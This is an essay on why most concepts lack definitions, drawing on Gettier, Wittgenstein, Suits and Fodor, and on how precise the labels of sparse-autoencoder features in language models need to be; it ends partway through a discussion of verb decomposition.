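# Why most concepts have no definitions, and how precise the label of a machine feature should be

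## Definitions, concepts and feature labels

A concept is what a person or system uses to sort things into a kind and to think about that kind. Someone who has the concept of a bird can tell most birds from most other animals and, on hearing that an unfamiliar animal is a bird, expects it to have feathers. From Plato until the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers who wrote on the subject believed that a concept has a definition, a set of conditions that all and only the things of that kind meet. Philosophers began to seriously challenge this view in the 1950s, and psychologists in the 1970s. Few psychologists accept it now, though some philosophers still hold qualified versions.

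Researchers in the much younger field of interpretability have run into a related difficulty. They study what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers. One of their methods breaks a network's internal activity into thousands or millions of small units, and the researchers give each unit a short description, such as "Arabic text". People often complain that these descriptions are vague. To judge that complaint, we need to know what philosophers required of a definition and what a unit's description describes.

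### The definitional theory

On the definitional, or classical, theory, to have a concept is to have in mind a few simpler concepts that together determine what it applies to. The stock example is the concept of a bachelor, which consists of the concepts unmarried, adult and man. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, state the theory as the claim that most concepts, especially those with a word of their own, encode necessary and sufficient conditions for their application. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it, so being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor. Conditions are jointly sufficient if anything that meets all of them falls under the concept. Being a man is not sufficient for being a bachelor, since husbands are men, but being an unmarried adult man is supposed to be.

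The conditions also have to be essential to the kind, and a condition can hold of every member without being essential. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, imagine that no bachelor anywhere wears a wedding band. A bare finger would then be as regular a mark of bachelors as being unmarried is, and yet it would be no part of what a bachelor is. They add that the theory leaves no room for disjunctive concepts, whose members qualify in one of several ways, as a strike in baseball may be either a called strike or a swinging one. One could write "called or swinging" as a single condition, but a theorist who allows himself that trick can turn any list of instances into a definition. (Smith and Medin use the psychologists' word "features" for the conditions. "Attributes" is safer here, because "feature" means something else in machine learning.)

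The theory lasted because it seemed to explain so much, including how people sort things and how they learn concepts. As *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2003) describes it, a person who wonders whether something is a bird breaks the concept into parts and checks whether each one applies. If any part doesn't, the thing is not a bird. A learner does the reverse, starting with the parts and putting them together. The psychologist Eve Clark proposed in 1973 that children learn "brother" in this way, beginning with "male" and "not adult". They later drop the restriction to children and add that a brother is a sibling and that the relation runs in both directions.

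Definitions also explain why some inferences are certain and others are only likely. If Smith is a bachelor, we can conclude that he is a man without further evidence, because "man" is part of the definition of "bachelor". Knowing only that Smith is a weight-lifter would make that conclusion probable at best.

Finally, a theory of concepts must explain reference, which is the relation between a concept and the things it applies to, whether or not people sort those things correctly. A person who takes a bat for a bird is mistaken, and on the definitional theory this is because the bat doesn't meet the definition of a bird. Laurence and Margolis regard this as the point that unifies the theory, because the conditions that people assemble when they learn a concept and check when they sort things also determine whether they are right. A critic who rejects definitions therefore needs another account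 of sorting, learning, inference and reference, and a single replacement may not explain all four.

### How a counterexample works

A single counterexample is enough to refute a definition. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the two ways a definition can fail, using squares as the example. "A four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad because it includes oblongs, and "a red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because it excludes blue squares. A definition of a square must hold for every possible square, so philosophers can use invented stories as counterexamples.

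The best known of these stories concerns knowledge. Many philosophers once found it natural to think that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) attributes versions of this view to Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer and argues that the three conditions are not sufficient. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

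Gettier states the two assumptions his argument needs. A person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones's prospects, and a person is also justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from a justified belief. A defender of the definition could deny one of these assumptions. Most philosophers who responded added further conditions to the definition instead, but Laurence and Margolis report that this has not produced an uncontroversial definition of knowledge.

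Gettier's case leaves open the possibility that truth, belief and justification are each necessary for knowledge, so a failed definition can still contain much that is right. The case also depends on readers seeing that Smith does not know, which they can do without being given a correct definition. They may be relying on a definition they cannot put into words. Margolis and Laurence mention this reply, but add that the general feeling in the field is that definitions are hard to find because there are none.

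Even the well-known definition of "bachelor" as an unmarried adult man is open to doubt. Margolis and Laurence point out that the Pope fits this definition but does not seem to be a bachelor.

Some philosophers have asked for more than necessary and sufficient conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two further requirements that concern vagueness. An analysis of a concept should settle whether each possible thing definitely falls under the concept or definitely does not, and it should contain no vague terms. "Unmarried adult man" might be the correct definition of "bachelor" and still leave it unclear whether a youth of seventeen is one, because "adult" has no precise boundary, at least outside the law. So a concept can have a definition and still be vague. Similarly, the label of a machine feature can be wrong about which inputs belong, or it can leave that unclear.

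### What a machine feature is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. As it processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word. Each position in the list is a neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in small artificial networks how this can happen. A network can store more properties than it has neurons if each property has its own direction in the space of activations, though the properties then interfere with one another somewhat. This arrangement is useful when only a few of the properties occur at a time. It remains a hypothesis that it also explains why neurons in large language models respond to unrelated things.

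Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to pull the mixture apart. This is a second, much smaller network, with an encoder that turns the model's activations into a new list of numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the encoder in one line:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b_{\text{in}})$$

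Here $h$ is the list of activations, $W_{\text{in}}$ is a table of learned weights with one row for each new unit, $b_{\text{in}}$ holds one learned offset per unit, and $\sigma$ is a function that, in its simplest version, turns negative numbers into zero. The result $z$ is usually several times longer than $h$, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any given input. Training keeps them at zero by penalising the total size of the entries in $z$, along with the error in the rebuilt activations.

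For labelling, a feature is one unit in this new list. It fires on an input when its value is above zero. Each row of weights acts as a pattern, and the unit's value measures how well the activations match it. Suppose a unit has an offset of −2. If an input's activations match the pattern with a score of 3.1, the unit's value is 1.1 and it fires. If the score is 1.4, the result is −0.6, which $\sigma$ turns into zero, so the unit doesn't fire.

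A feature therefore either fires or doesn't, although how well it matches the input is a matter of degree, and the cutoff depends partly on the design of the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues describe one variant that learns a separate threshold for each feature. Another, the top-k design, keeps only the k largest values for each input, so a feature can fail to fire on a text merely because enough other features had larger values.

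To label a feature, researchers show a language model some texts on which the feature has a high value and some on which it has a low value, and ask what the high-value texts have in common. The answer, usually a short phrase, becomes the label. The researchers can then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's values.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of feature labels, which vary widely. One feature has the label "Byzantine Empire" and fires on an English passage about the Blues and Greens of Constantinople, and on French and Spanish passages about the eastern empire and its ruler. Another feature's label, "something that ends in 'it'", describes spelling. A third feature, from an autoencoder trained on news headlines, has the label "protests or actions of dissent". One of its headlines is about clergy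 marching in Baltimore, which plainly fits the label. Another begins "This May Be the Most Important Battle Of Our Times", and it is unclear whether that headline concerns a protest.

### What makes a feature interpretable

Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders as tools for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. As a preliminary, they define a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have, expressed as a description in ordinary language. They define an interpretable feature as one whose values "correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept".

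Taken strictly, this has the form of a classical definition, with the presence of the concept both necessary and sufficient for the feature to fire. The philosopher's two kinds of counterexample would then apply. A label is too broad if the feature does not fire on a text that fits it, and too narrow if the feature fires on a text that does not fit. The wording also implies that every text either has the concept or lacks it, which is close to the Encyclopedia's requirement of a precise boundary. Peng and colleagues probably do not mean it so strictly, since a few paragraphs later they describe scoring a label by its agreement with the feature's values. Such a score allows for better and worse labels, though it still compares them with an ideal that has a precise boundary.

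The training of a sparse autoencoder penalises poor reconstruction and too much activity, but it does not take human concepts into account. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes two approaches: starting with a human concept and looking for a unit that matches it, or starting with a unit and looking for a concept that describes the inputs on which it fires. Labelling takes the second approach, where one unit may match several concepts and several units may match the same concept.

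Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that "feature" is itself hard to define satisfactorily, and they considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two features. The second, any property that humans can understand, is too narrow because it excludes, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network could learn but that no chemist has yet recognised. The third is any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to representing. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular and warned against settling on one too early, but they worked with it and still got results.

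Usage is still unsettled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the word is applied to neurons, directions and components of circuits, and treats this as a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether every unit of a sparse autoencoder corresponds to a concept in the philosopher's sense, since some may correspond to whole propositions or to attitudes such as goals.

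Barez and colleagues offer a working definition of a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. It need not have a natural description in human terms. A feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in the space of activations, such as a direction, whose activation predicts the concept's presence or expression and is causally relevant to it. Researchers test causal relevance by raising or suppressing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, for example whether it writes more or less about blue things.

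This definition is less strict than Peng and colleagues' in that a feature can be predictive to varying degrees, so it requires no clean line between presence and absence. But it adds a causal requirement, and a label written from example texts cannot establish that a feature meets it. In the surrounding discussion, Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, but their definition of "concept" omits this restriction.

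Would everyday concepts meet the demand for a single concept that is clearly present or absent? If not, what should researchers require of a feature's label instead?

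## "Game": Wittgenstein's case against a common essence

The best-known argument against definitions concerns the concept of a game. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made it in a few pages of his *Philosophical Investigations*, a book of numbered remarks published in 1953, two years after his death.

Wittgenstein used games as an example to make a point about language. In §65 he imagines a reader who complains that he has talked about all sorts of uses of language and never said what makes them all language. He admits this, and replies that they have no one thing in common that makes us use the same word for them all. He says we call them all "language" because they are related to one another in many different ways. Fortis, in *Family resemblance and semantics*, describes the idea of family resemblance as an antidote to Wittgenstein's own first attempts to define the essence of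 terms like "proposition" and "language".

### Looking at games

In §66 Wittgenstein lists board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests, and asks what is common to them all. He tells the reader to look at actual games to find out, rather than argue that they must have something in common because we call them all games.

He then considers features that all games might share. He asks whether they are all amusing, and tells the reader to compare chess with noughts and crosses. He also asks whether players always compete, or win and lose. Patience, a card game for one, has no competition between players, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Skill and luck play different parts in different games, and skill in chess is not much like skill in tennis. Ring-a-ring o' roses, in which children hold hands, run in a circle singing and fall down at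 the end of the song, is amusing but lacks most of the other features.

Gettier's story about the coins showed that three conditions were not sufficient for knowledge. Wittgenstein uses examples to show that a condition is not necessary. The card game patience, for instance, is a game without competition. Such examples cannot show that games have nothing in common, because all games are activities. Juul makes a similar point about families in *Ring a Ring o’ Roses as a Game*, noting that their members usually share traits such as being carbon-based. So Wittgenstein's claim has to be that no trait shared by all games is what makes us call them games.

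Wittgenstein finds a network of similarities instead of a common essence. The similarities overlap and criss-cross, as build, eye colour, gait and temperament do among members of a family, so he calls them family resemblances. He also compares extending a concept to spinning a thread by twisting fibre on fibre. The thread can be strong even though no single fibre runs through its whole length.

The philosopher Renford Bambrough later gave a more exact example, which Manser (1967), in *Games and Family Resemblances*, quotes. Suppose that ten attributes make up the Churchill face, among them a high forehead, bushy eyebrows, a Roman nose and a cleft chin. Each of ten Churchills has nine of the ten, and each lacks a different one. Then no attribute is common to all ten people, though everyone can see the likeness. Manser turns this into a general model in which a thing belongs if it has at least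 $i$ of the $n$ attributes on a list. Any two members must then share at least

$$2i - n$$

attributes. For the Churchills that is 18 − 10 = 8, so any two of them look very much alike. If four out of ten attributes were enough, the result would be negative, and two members might have none of the ten in common.

### Three separate claims

In these pages, Wittgenstein claims that no common attribute makes us call all games by that name, that the concept of a game has no sharp boundary, and that we use the concept perfectly well without such an attribute or boundary. Readers often reduce these three claims to a single doctrine, that "game" is a family resemblance concept.

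A concept can have a sharp boundary even if its members have no attribute in common. If nine of the ten attributes are enough for a Churchill face, every face either qualifies or does not. (The rule would still not satisfy a definitional theorist, who does not accept "any nine of these ten" as a single condition.) Wittgenstein allows for such concepts in §68, where he says that one can use "number" for a rigidly limited concept by listing the kinds that count, such as cardinal, rational and real numbers. Conversely, a concept's members can share an attribute even if its boundary is not sharp. Every bachelor is an adult, but it is unclear whether a youth of seventeen can be a bachelor.

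Wittgenstein's evidence that "game" has blurred edges is that we cannot say where games stop, because nobody has drawn the line. Patience and the child with the ball do not show that the edges are blurred. In Manser's borderline case, someone at a party calls for a game and a guest suggests Russian roulette. The shocked silence may mean that the suggestion falls outside the concept, at least for that company.

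Wittgenstein also claims that a blurred concept is still usable, which the German logician Gottlob Frege would have rejected. Frege compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area at all. He could have agreed with everything else Wittgenstein says about games and concluded that everyday speakers do not have a proper concept of them.

### How exact a concept needs to be

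Wittgenstein takes Frege to mean that nobody can do anything with an area without a sharp boundary. In reply, he describes two people in a city square. One points and says "Stand roughly there." The speaker has drawn no boundary and may have none in mind, but the other person knows where to go. Wittgenstein thinks we explain what games are in the same way. We describe some games, add that these "and similar things" are games, and expect the learner to go on from there. He does not consider the examples a poor substitute for a definition we know but cannot express, and he notes that a learner can misunderstand a definition too.

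Wittgenstein makes a similar point about measurement. People measured distances in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. They could give directions to a buried box without that definition, though a surveyor might need it. Wittgenstein anticipates the objection that the pace was not an exact measure until then. He replies that it was an inexact one, and that the objector has yet to define exactness.

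In §88 he explains why that definition is hard to give. To call something inexact is to criticize it for achieving its goal less well than something more exact would, so the criticism makes no sense until we know the goal. Nobody is being inexact who leaves the odd feet out of the sun's distance, or who orders a table without specifying its width to a thousandth of an inch. A host who asks a guest to come at exactly one o'clock does not mean what an astronomer means by "exactly". We could replace "roughly there" with a chalk line around the spot, but a chalk line has breadth. The edge between two colours would be finer, but then we would have to say what counts as overstepping it and which instruments decide, and past a certain point the extra exactness has no function.

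Wittgenstein acknowledges a limit to this defence of vague concepts. We can draw a boundary for a special purpose, and the blurred concept is too vague for that purpose. Manser imagines a puritan community that wants to ban games on Sundays. Its lawmakers would need an exact definition, although the same people had never needed one to play games or teach them to their children. Whether a concept is exact enough therefore depends on what we use it for, which will matter when we ask how exact a feature's label should be.

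People might use "game" successfully by following a definition that they cannot put into words, as Margolis and Laurence pointed out. Wittgenstein considers this possibility in §§75 and 76. He says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around games, he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. But a hidden definition could still exist, because speakers follow rules of grammar that they would not recognise if a linguist wrote them down, and they might also fail to recognise their own definition of "game". The examples of the square and the pace show that people can use a concept without being able to state its boundary. To show that no boundary exists, even a hidden one, Wittgenstein would need other evidence, such as competent speakers who disagree about whether Russian roulette is a game when nothing further could settle the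 matter.

### A common attribute that looking would miss

Wittgenstein's advice to "look and see" is good only if we look in the right place. Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, imagines watching a man shuffle cards, lay them out in piles and turn them over one by one. Asked what game he is playing, he says he is telling fortunes. This looks very much like solitaire (patience), but it is not a game. Similarly, two boys in an angry fight may look very much like two wrestlers in a gymnasium. If we went by visible resemblance, we would group solitaire with fortune-telling and wrestling matches with fights, but we actually group solitaire with cribbage and wrestling with weight-lifting.

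Mandelbaum concludes that something besides visible resemblance guides our use of the word "game", and he finds a hint of it in Wittgenstein's own comparison. Strangers can have the same nose and chin, but we speak of a family resemblance, in the literal sense, only when people are related. Family members therefore do share something, their ancestry, which is a relation and can't be seen in a face. Games might similarly share a purpose that isn't stated in their rules. Mandelbaum suggests that games can be of absorbing, non-practical interest to those who play or watch.

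This would be too broad as a definition, because operas hold the same kind of interest. It is also not quite fair to say that Wittgenstein considered only what a rule book would describe, since he asks whether all games are amusing. But Mandelbaum claims only that Wittgenstein's short search does not rule out a common attribute, and he seems to be right. He does not offer a definition or claim that there must be one. The other two claims are unaffected. Interest comes in degrees, so a concept that depended on it could still have blurred edges, and people who had never thought about the purpose of games could still talk about them successfully.

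### Suits's definition of playing a game

Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, looked harder. Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, proposed a definition and argued for it step by step, and in 1978 he published a revised version in *The Grasshopper*, a comic philosophical dialogue. The short form is that playing a game is a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, quotes both this and the full version, which comes to four conditions:

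- The player tries to bring about a specific state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game. Suits calls it the prelusory goal, from the Latin word for a game. In golf it is a ball in a hole.
- The player uses only means that the rules permit.
- The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- The player accepts the rules just because they make this activity possible. Suits calls this the lusory attitude.

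According to a passage quoted in *Games are not* (2017), Suits held that the lusory attitude completes a formula that gives necessary and sufficient conditions. Wittgenstein thought we would not find a definition of this kind.

In his 1967 paper, Suits explains why he needed each part. He argues that a player has another goal besides winning. In chess it is an arrangement of the pieces in which the opponent's king cannot escape, and a cheat could produce it by sliding a knight along a diagonal. The rules make this arrangement harder to reach. Winning means reaching it under the rules, so an illegal move is no shortcut to victory. With this distinction, Suits answers the objection that golfers are efficient, since they aim to get the ball into the hole with a club in as few strokes as possible, and a club is the only means to that aim.

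The lusory attitude excludes cases in which people limit their means for some other reason. Suits imagines someone trying to save a colleague from a murderer while refusing, on moral grounds, to kill the attacker. The rescuer has a goal and rejects the most efficient means to it, but he isn't playing a game, because he accepts the restriction on moral grounds and not because it makes a game possible. By contrast, a man who is finding his way out of a labyrinth for its own sake will decline a lift from a friend who appears overhead in a helicopter. Someone who merely wanted to get outside, and was keeping to the paths to avoid damaging the walls, would accept it.

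In 1967 Suits required that making the activity possible be the "sole reason" for accepting the rules. A professional footballer can meet this condition even though he plays for money, because it concerns why he accepts the rules, not why he wants to play. He wants to play football because it pays, but he accepts the offside rule because without such rules there would be no football for him to play. Suits himself regarded professionals as people who play a game for a further reason. On this reading the definition correctly includes the footballer, though the words "sole reason" and "just because" can suggest that it excludes him, since he would lose his wages if he ignored the rules.

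Ring-a-ring o' roses is a harder case. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* (2019) objects that this game seems to have no goal independent of the game itself. One could say that the goal is to be on the ground and that the rules forbid the efficient method, sitting down at once, but the children are not trying to get to the ground and accepting a song and a circle as obstacles. The same article argues that throwing a ball back and forth may have no rules at all. Nobody playing catch appeals to a rule or accuses anyone of cheating, and a rule that a philosopher writes down afterwards only describes what the players were already doing.

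A defender of Suits could reply that ring-a-ring o' roses is really a dance, and that people who call it a game are using the word loosely. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues along similar lines that Suits was seeking the essence of games, not the common usage of the word. The 2019 critique replies that this begs the question, because Wittgenstein disputed that there is such an essence. The critique has the stronger argument, because Wittgenstein asked what makes us use one word for all these activities, and setting some of them aside does not answer his question.

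Stone, in *Games and Family Resemblances*, proposes a definition that might do better. On this definition, a game is an activity defined by rules, in which some state counts as success only because of an arbitrary rule, and which people typically pursue for recreation or to sharpen their skills. Chess qualifies, since its makers could have kept all the moves and made the winner the first to queen three pawns. So does ring-a-ring o' roses, where players succeed by falling down more or less on the last line but could have decided that the last to reach the ground succeeds. Waltzing doesn't qualify, because no rule makes a graceful waltz better than a clumsy one. Nor does doing sums for fun, because nobody could keep the rest of arithmetic and choose a different answer to 2 + 2. Boxing is doubtful, since a knockout would win a fight even if no rule made it a win, and Stone notes that people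 do hesitate to call boxing a game.

Stone's definition is impressive, but the doubt about catch applies to it too. It is not clear that children have any rule about success when they all fall down in ring-a-ring-a-roses. Stone also has to say that Wittgenstein's child with the ball is playing a game if the child follows a rule that makes catching the ball a success, but not if the child simply enjoys throwing and catching. An onlooker would call it a game in both cases, or might not care.

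In §§76 and 77, Wittgenstein compares defining a blurred concept to drawing a sharp picture that corresponds to a blurred one. If the original has a hazy red rectangle, several different sharp rectangles would do equally well, and each would be akin to the original without being the same. Suits and Stone agree about chess and golf but disagree about ring-a-ring o' roses. We would expect this pattern if each had drawn a sharp picture of a concept with blurred edges, but also if one of them had simply made a mistake.

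McGinn, in *Against Family Resemblance*, says that Suits's analysis refutes Wittgenstein's claim that games have nothing in common. That is too strong while the singing and throwing games remain in dispute. But Suits did find a structure common to golf, chess, racing and the high jump that nothing in Wittgenstein's list of attributes suggests, so Wittgenstein's claim is much less secure than it looked in §66. According to Juul, Suits complained in his preface that Wittgenstein's look at games had been "fleeting".

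The claim that "game" has no sharp boundary holds up better. Suppose a woman walking to work half-heartedly avoids the cracks in the pavement, and forgets about them when she is late. Suits's definition doesn't settle whether she is playing a game, because it is unclear whether she has accepted a rule, and "accept" is no sharper than "game". Stone's "typically" leaves room for doubt in the same way. Suits's method also depends on the claim that we can use the concept without a definition. He rejects one proposal because it would imply that a racing driver who puts the race above a child's life is not playing a game. To see that this implication is false, Suits and his readers must already be able to recognise a game, four pages before he gives his definition.

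### Whether resemblance is too cheap

The fortune-teller's cards also raise a problem for Wittgenstein's positive account. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so if a concept depended only on resemblance, there would be no limit to what it covered. McGinn notes that some dogs, and even clouds, look like someone who looks like Winston Churchill. Mandelbaum quotes Robert Richman, who wrote in 1962 that family resemblance may explain why we extend a word to new cases but does not seem to limit the process.

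Manser thinks the trouble starts earlier. Before we can list the attributes that games have or lack, we must know which activities are games and which of their attributes are relevant to their being games. In a wedding photograph, we may notice that everyone has the same nose, but we learn from the caption who belongs to the family, and a guest with that nose does not belong to it.

One reply is that Wittgenstein never meant resemblance to decide membership. *Family resemblances and criteria*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, argues that readers have his comparison backwards: the Churchills resemble one another because they are a family, not the other way round. This reading fits the word "family", but it is hard to reconcile with §65, where Wittgenstein says that we call all these things "language" because of the relationships between them.

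A remark in §67 suggests a better reply. We call something a number, Wittgenstein writes, perhaps because it is related to several things that people have called numbers until now. Past usage would then supply the limit. Fortune-telling resembles patience, but speakers never followed that resemblance, and they did follow the one between patience and cribbage. This records where the concept stopped without explaining why it stopped there, and an explanation might well bring in purposes, as Mandelbaum expected. (Psychologists later looked for a limit in experiments, by also comparing the members of a category with things outside it.)

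This is therefore a serious objection to the idea that resemblance explains what makes something a game. It gives us no reason to think that games have a common attribute or a sharp boundary, or that people need either to use the word. But it leaves us without a full explanation of how they use it.

### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, an associate of Wittgenstein's from Vienna, pointed out in 1945 that even if a concept has no doubtful cases now, some can arise later. He called this open texture. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes his remark that we cannot completely foresee all the conditions in which we will have to use a word for a material thing. We might not know what to call a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or a metal that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. "Pink" is vague because speakers already waver over some shades. "Gold" need not be vague in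 this way, but its present use doesn't settle what to call the radiating metal.

Some surprises of this kind have happened. For most of history, the woman whose egg became a child was also the woman who gave birth to it, and nobody needed to say which of these made her its mother. When doctors became able to place an embryo from one woman's egg in another woman's womb, the established use of "mother" did not determine which woman was the real mother.

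Waismann probably owed much of this to Wittgenstein, whose drafts he had seen. In §80 Wittgenstein describes a chair that disappears as he goes to fetch it, comes back so that he can touch it, and disappears again. He says that we have no rules for whether to call such a thing a chair, and that we do not miss them. Ben-Yami, who traces the connection, prefers Wittgenstein's treatment and complains that Waismann fails to separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The two are easy to confuse because a case like the chair can raise both. We might be unsure whether the chair had really gone or our eyes had deceived us, which is a doubt about the facts. Even if we knew exactly what had happened, we might have a doubt about the concept, because we could still be unsure whether "chair" was the word for it.

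Waismann thought that mathematical concepts have no open texture, though Shapiro (2025) argues that this is not quite right. The open texture of everyday concepts makes it very hard for a definition to settle every possible case, because the words of the definition are everyday words too. Manser's puritans could write Suits's four conditions into their Sunday law and add a ruling on Russian roulette. This would remove the vagueness they knew about, but their magistrates could still face a pastime that nobody had imagined when the law was written.

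## "Paint" and "kill": Fodor's arguments that words are not definitions in disguise

Wittgenstein could be right about "game", and words that cover less varied ground could still have definitions. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) argued that hardly any ordinary word has a correct definition, even verbs that look much easier to define, such as "paint" and "kill". He rejected the definition of "paint" as "cover with paint" and of "kill" as "cause to die". Fodor had earlier held the opposite view. In 1963 he and Jerrold Katz published a theory on which "bachelor" has, at the level of meaning, the same structure as the phrase "unmarried adult male".

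### Painting a ceiling and dipping a brush

Fodor discussed "paint" in a 1981 essay on innate ideas. He began with the obvious definition: to paint a thing is to cover its surface with paint. This works in most cases, including unfamiliar ones, such as rollers and sprays for someone who has only seen people paint with brushes. But if a vat explodes in a paint factory and covers the workers with paint, the explosion has not painted them.

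An explosion is not an agent, so we might require that a person do the covering. But a worker who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes in paint has not painted them. We could add that the painter must cover the surface on purpose. Michelangelo covers the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint on purpose, but according to Fodor he is painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling as a decorator might. Fodor therefore tries requiring that the painter's main intention be to have the surface covered, which is true of the decorator but not of Michelangelo.

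But when Michelangelo dips his brush, he covers the bristles with paint on purpose, and he dips it in order to get a brush covered with paint. He meets every condition so far, yet he is not painting his brush.

The ceiling is a debatable example, since people do say that Michelangelo painted it. Perhaps "paint" has one sense for decorating and another for making pictures. The brush is a better example because he isn't painting it in either sense.

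We could add the condition that a painter must want the paint to stay where it is. This would exclude Michelangelo's brush, since he wants paint on it only so that he can put it somewhere else. But it would also exclude a child who brushes paint onto half a potato to print with it. She does seem to be painting the potato, even though she wants the paint to end up on paper. Someone may find a condition that excludes the brush and includes the potato, but each repair so far has dealt with the case that prompted it and failed on another.

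In all of these cases, something is covered with paint but not painted. None of them suggests that one can paint a surface without putting paint on it. Covering with paint may therefore well be necessary for painting, but, as with the definition of knowledge that Gettier attacked, nobody can say what to add to complete the definition. Even this incomplete definition relies on the noun "paint", which would need a definition of its own.

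### Kiparsky on what paint is for

The linguist Paul Kiparsky thinks the missing condition comes from a general rule for English verbs made from nouns. If an action is named after a thing, the action must involve a canonical use of that thing, which is roughly what the thing is for. An explosion is not a use of paint. Dipping a brush in paint is a step towards using it, but paint is not made for coating brushes. The rule also applies to other verbs. Someone who stores a saddle on the back of a sofa has put a saddle on the sofa but has not saddled it.

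This also explains how people can judge cases they have never encountered. A child who knows the general rule and what people use paint for can work out that an exploding vat of paint does not paint people, even though nobody teaches the child this.

Kiparsky's rule is the best answer to the paint example, and it suggests that Fodor gave up too soon. Whether it is a definition depends on how strict we are about what counts as one. "To put paint on something as a canonical use of paint" has the right form, and it handles the factory and brush examples. But "canonical use" has no precise boundary and depends on everything people know about what paint is for. Someone who flicks paint at a wall to test the colour may or may not be using it canonically. This vagueness doesn't refute the rule, because a definition may contain a vague term, as "unmarried adult man" does. The word's meaning still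 depends on general knowledge about paint, which a short list of simpler concepts would not contain.

In *Impossible Words?*, Fodor and Ernest Lepore later attacked one argument for a related proposal by the linguists Ken Hale and Samuel Jay Keyser, who derived "saddle" from something like "put a saddle on" and "shelve" from "put on a shelf". The argument infers the hidden structure of existing verbs from verbs that no language seems able to have. Fodor and Lepore say it fails whatever the right account of such verbs is, so they leave room for Kiparsky's rule.

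### "Kill" and "cause to die"

"Cause to die" is too broad as a definition of "kill" as well. A man who talks a friend into a walking holiday, on which lightning strikes her, may have caused her to die, but he hasn't killed her. The usual fix is to require that the killer cause the death directly. Martin, in *Time in probabilistic causation*, describes this as the traditional view of verbs like "kill", but argues that it fails under two existing accounts of directness, one of them Fodor's. Directness causes trouble because someone who posts poisoned chocolates can kill the victim, even though the death also depends on the postal service delivering them and the victim eating them. Martin instead defines directness by whether the cause was sufficient for its effect from the start. A definition of "kill" that relied on this account would also have to explain what makes a cause sufficient.

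Fodor's own objection, published in 1970, was about grammar. Some linguists at the time held that a sentence with "kill" comes from an underlying sentence with "cause to die". If so, the two expressions should behave alike. Harley's *Lexical decomposition in modern syntactic theory* describes three ways in which they don't.

We can say that John caused Bill to die on Saturday by poisoning him on Friday, but it is odd to say that John killed Bill on Saturday by poisoning him on Friday. "Cause to die" describes two events, which can have different dates, while "kill" seems to describe only one.

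Fodor argues that "kill" doesn't mean "cause to die", because the two allow different readings. "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue" can mean that Bill swallowed his own tongue. "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue" can only mean that John did the swallowing, which is bizarre. We can say "Bill died by swallowing his tongue", so if "kill" contained a hidden "Bill die", the second sentence should also be able to mean that Bill did the swallowing.

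The remaining difference concerns the phrase "did so". We can say "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised us that she did so", where "did so" means "died". We cannot say "John killed Mary, and it surprised us that she did so", because "killed" contains no "die" for "did so" to refer back to.

### "Make dead" instead of "cause to die"

Harley replies that these differences show only that "kill" does not contain "die". She proposes that verbs of this sort combine a causal element with a resulting state, so "kill" is closer to "make dead". Phrases with "make" and a state behave like "kill". If Mary made John sick by eating too much, it was Mary who ate too much, even though John's overeating would be a more likely cause of his sickness. Nor can we say "John made Mary happy, and it surprised us that she did so". Harley also holds that the causing and the resulting state belong to a single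 event, so they cannot have separate dates.

She also has independent evidence that some verbs have parts. "John opened the door again" can be true even if John had never opened that door before, as long as it had been open at some earlier time. The natural explanation is that "again" can apply to a part of the verb that means only "open". In some languages the parts are visible. In Japanese, "rise" is *agaru* and "raise" is *ageru*, which share a root but have different endings, and Harley reports that Japanese has hundreds of such pairs.

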